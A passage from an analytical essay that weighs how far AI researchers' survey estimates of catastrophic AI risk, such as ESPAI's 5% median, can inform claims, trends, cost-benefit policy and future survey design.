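According to Grace and colleagues, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists gave "extremely bad" outcomes a chance of at least 5%. If non-respondents resembled these optimists, the median for the whole field would be slightly below 5%. AI Impacts has good reasons to doubt that worried researchers dominate its sample, including the 5% median among people who had hardly thought about the subject. But a fairly small difference between respondents and non-respondents would be enough to make 5% too high as a lower bound for the field's median.

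### Uses that don't require an accurate number

The survey can still test claims about what researchers think. Grace writes in the *FAQ* that people have often assumed or stated that nobody working in AI worries about existential risk, and that this would be a strong reason for the public to relax if it were true. The results contradict that claim. On the question with the lowest answers, 38% of 2,704 people gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Even if nobody else in the field is worried, that is more than 1,000 researchers, or over 5% of everyone AI Impacts reached.

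The claim that most researchers don't dismiss the risk also depends on nonrespondents being at least roughly similar to respondents. A majority of respondents gave at least 5% on each of the four questions. The claim would be wrong about them only if many meant a far smaller probability than they wrote. Grace and colleagues report that 38% to 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, depending on the question. This range is better than a single figure because it shows how much the wording matters.

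AI Impacts also collected evidence that doesn't depend on probabilities. In 2023 it showed some respondents a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and 54% of them called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But they generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. Separately, 55% said people's concerns about future risks from AI come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Many researchers evidently take the risk seriously and also think other people worry about it for the wrong reasons.

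A survey median can also reasonably be used to track change, as long as the wording stays the same. A bias that raises the answers equally in both years disappears when one year's mean is subtracted from the other's. On the general question, the rise in the mean from 16.2% in 2023 to 18.3% in 2024 can be informative even if both figures are too high. But the bias may not stay constant. The respondents change from survey to survey, and some may have read in the news that AI researchers put the risk at 5%. If they repeat that number, the median will look more stable than researchers' own views are.

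The direction of a change is usually more reliable than its size. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the research organization RAND in April 2026, rates the consistency of various signals about the arrival of human-level AI. It rates the general shift towards earlier dates as highly robust and specific dates as having low robustness. In ESPAI, for example, the HLMI and FAOL forecasts both moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, HLMI by 13 years and FAOL by 48. RAND's ratings don't cover catastrophe estimates, where the case for a trend is weaker. The mean for "extremely bad" fell between 2022 and 2023, while the mean for the general question rose between 2023 and 2024.

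Groups that answer the same question can also be compared, because any bias they share cancels out. Comparisons between surveys with different questions are much less safe. Grace and colleagues list four surveys about AI and jobs. In a Gallup poll, 75% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and in a Harvard poll, 68% were concerned about mass unemployment. In a YouGov poll, 50% were concerned about AI replacing jobs, and 47% of ESPAI's researchers were seriously concerned that near-full automation would leave most people economically powerless. These percentages alone don't show that researchers worry less than the public. Grace and colleagues suggest that the severity of the outcome in each question may explain part of the difference. Even with the same wording, a comparison can be unfair if the groups understand "severe disempowerment" differently.

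### Putting the number into a calculation

A cost-benefit calculation needs more from the survey than any of these uses, because the bias no longer cancels out. Suppose a policy costs C and would remove a share r of the risk, and a government values avoiding a catastrophe at L. If p is the probability of catastrophe without the policy, the policy is worthwhile when

p × r × L > C

A policy that costs $1 trillion and removes a tenth of the risk breaks even at a probability of 10% if avoiding a catastrophe is worth $100 trillion. The policy is then worth its cost at the general mean of 16.2% but not at the five-outcome mean of 9%, so the question's wording decides the matter. If the government values avoiding a catastrophe at a hundred times as much, the policy breaks even at 0.1% and is worth its cost at all the ESPAI figures and at the superforecasters' 0.38%. The choice between 5% and 10%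 would no longer matter, but a shared bias that had raised the estimates from 0.01% to 5% would still matter.

A government that gives every researcher's answer equal weight should also base this calculation on the mean rather than the median, because the expected loss is proportional to the probability. For the general question, the mean is 16.2% and the median is 5%. They differ by a factor of about three, which is more than any difference between the means of the four wordings.

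No ESPAI question measures r, the share of the risk that a policy would remove. RAND makes a similar point about forecasts in general. Knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening gives a decision-maker little information about whether a particular action would change that chance. RAND recommends asking how a forecast would differ under different policies.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways, and that all of them fail for AI extinction. The forecaster can use the frequency of similar past events, but there are none. She can use a reliable theory, as astronomers do when they extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones, but nobody has such a theory of AI. Or she can ask others to trust her judgment because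 of her track record, but nobody has a relevant one.

Even a long record on other questions might not help. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They estimate that if the two forecast different sets of events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell from their scores that the first is better. Their example makes the problem look harder than it has to be, because most of the events in it aren't rare. If both forecast the same events, and each event had less than a 1% chance, roughly a thousand forecasts would be enough. But their main objection still holds, because someone who proved good at forecasting other rare events might still be bad at forecasting human extinction.

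Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that averaging helps, because forecasters may share the same biases. People may go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and colleagues then reinforce that belief. In the error formula, b could be large and positive. The argument is plausible, but it provides no estimate of b. They conclude that policymakers should ignore aggregate numbers from a survey of researchers.

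This conclusion is right about the cost-benefit calculation but too strong for the other uses. If a minister says that nobody in the field takes the risk seriously, a survey is the natural way to check. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people often cite probabilities merely to signal that some experts think the risk is significant. They doubt that numbers help even with this, because people interpret them so differently. For example, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her view techno-optimistic because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

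Grace replies in the *FAQ* that governments can't avoid guessing, because any decision to rush or regulate a technology already depends on a guess about how large its benefits and harms will be. Where no trustworthy model exists, she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unacknowledged guess. By the error formula, this is true if the researchers' shared bias is smaller than the decision-maker's own error. That seems likely when the decision-maker knows little about AI, but the survey can't establish it.

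One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is hard to know if nobody can estimate that risk. They place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom. A government can reasonably adopt that principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

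Although their conclusions differ, neither side wants anyone to act on the exact numbers. Grace calls them rough estimates and thinks they should often lead to urgent, more careful analysis. The RAND review lists framing effects among the limitations of expert surveys and takes a position between the two sides. It advises governments to use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, as military planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. For that purpose, an estimate of 5% would usually lead to the same decision as one of 10%.

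### Surveys that would tell us more

AI Impacts could learn much more from a similar number of respondents by giving each person several wordings. Suppose it wants to measure the gap between two questions. If ρ is the correlation between a person's two answers, the variance of the measured gap is

separate groups: 4s²/n

same people: 2s²(1 − ρ)/n

If answers to the two questions have a correlation of 0.9, asking everyone both gives the same precision as asking each person one, with one-twentieth as many people. With a correlation of 0.5, it takes a quarter as many. People might adjust their second answer to match the first, so AI Impacts could randomize the order and analyze the first answers separately. This would also keep the results comparable with earlier waves. One of the added questions should ask about extinction alone.

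Kauk's prompt is a useful model for what else to ask. It asked each language model for a probability, a 90% range around it, the most likely cause and a short explanation. When reasoning was raised from medium to maximum, the models' estimates barely changed, but the upper ends of their ranges rose by 2.7 points. A researcher who thinks harder about AI risk might likewise keep her estimate of 5% but become less sure of it, and a survey that accepts only a single number would not record that change.

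Explanations of respondents' estimates would partly meet Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that forecasters describe their evidence and how they used it. They would also show how many researchers based their answers on earlier surveys or other people's forecasts, and so added little independent information. ESPAI takes about 16 minutes, so asking everyone to write a justification might put people off. But AI Impacts already gives open-ended questions to a random subset of respondents, and it could ask a similar subset to explain their answers to the extinction questions.

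A "no view" option would show how much the people without an estimate affect the results. AI Impacts should offer it to a random half of the respondents, because some people with a view might choose it to save effort. Suppose 30% of that half choose "no view" and the rest average 14%, while the half without the option averages 16.2%. If the 70% with a view answer the same way in both halves, the average answer from people without one is

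(16.2% − 0.7 × 14%) / 0.3 ≈ 21%

These numbers are invented, but the calculation would work with real ones. If as many people responded as answered the general question in 2023, the standard error would be about four points, small enough to tell whether people without a view typically write something near 5% or near 20%.

None of these changes would bring in answers from researchers who ignore the invitation. To address this, Grace suggests paying some people much more than the current $50 and measuring how the answers change. If the better-paid group had a higher response rate and the same median, the 5% would be a safer description of the whole field.
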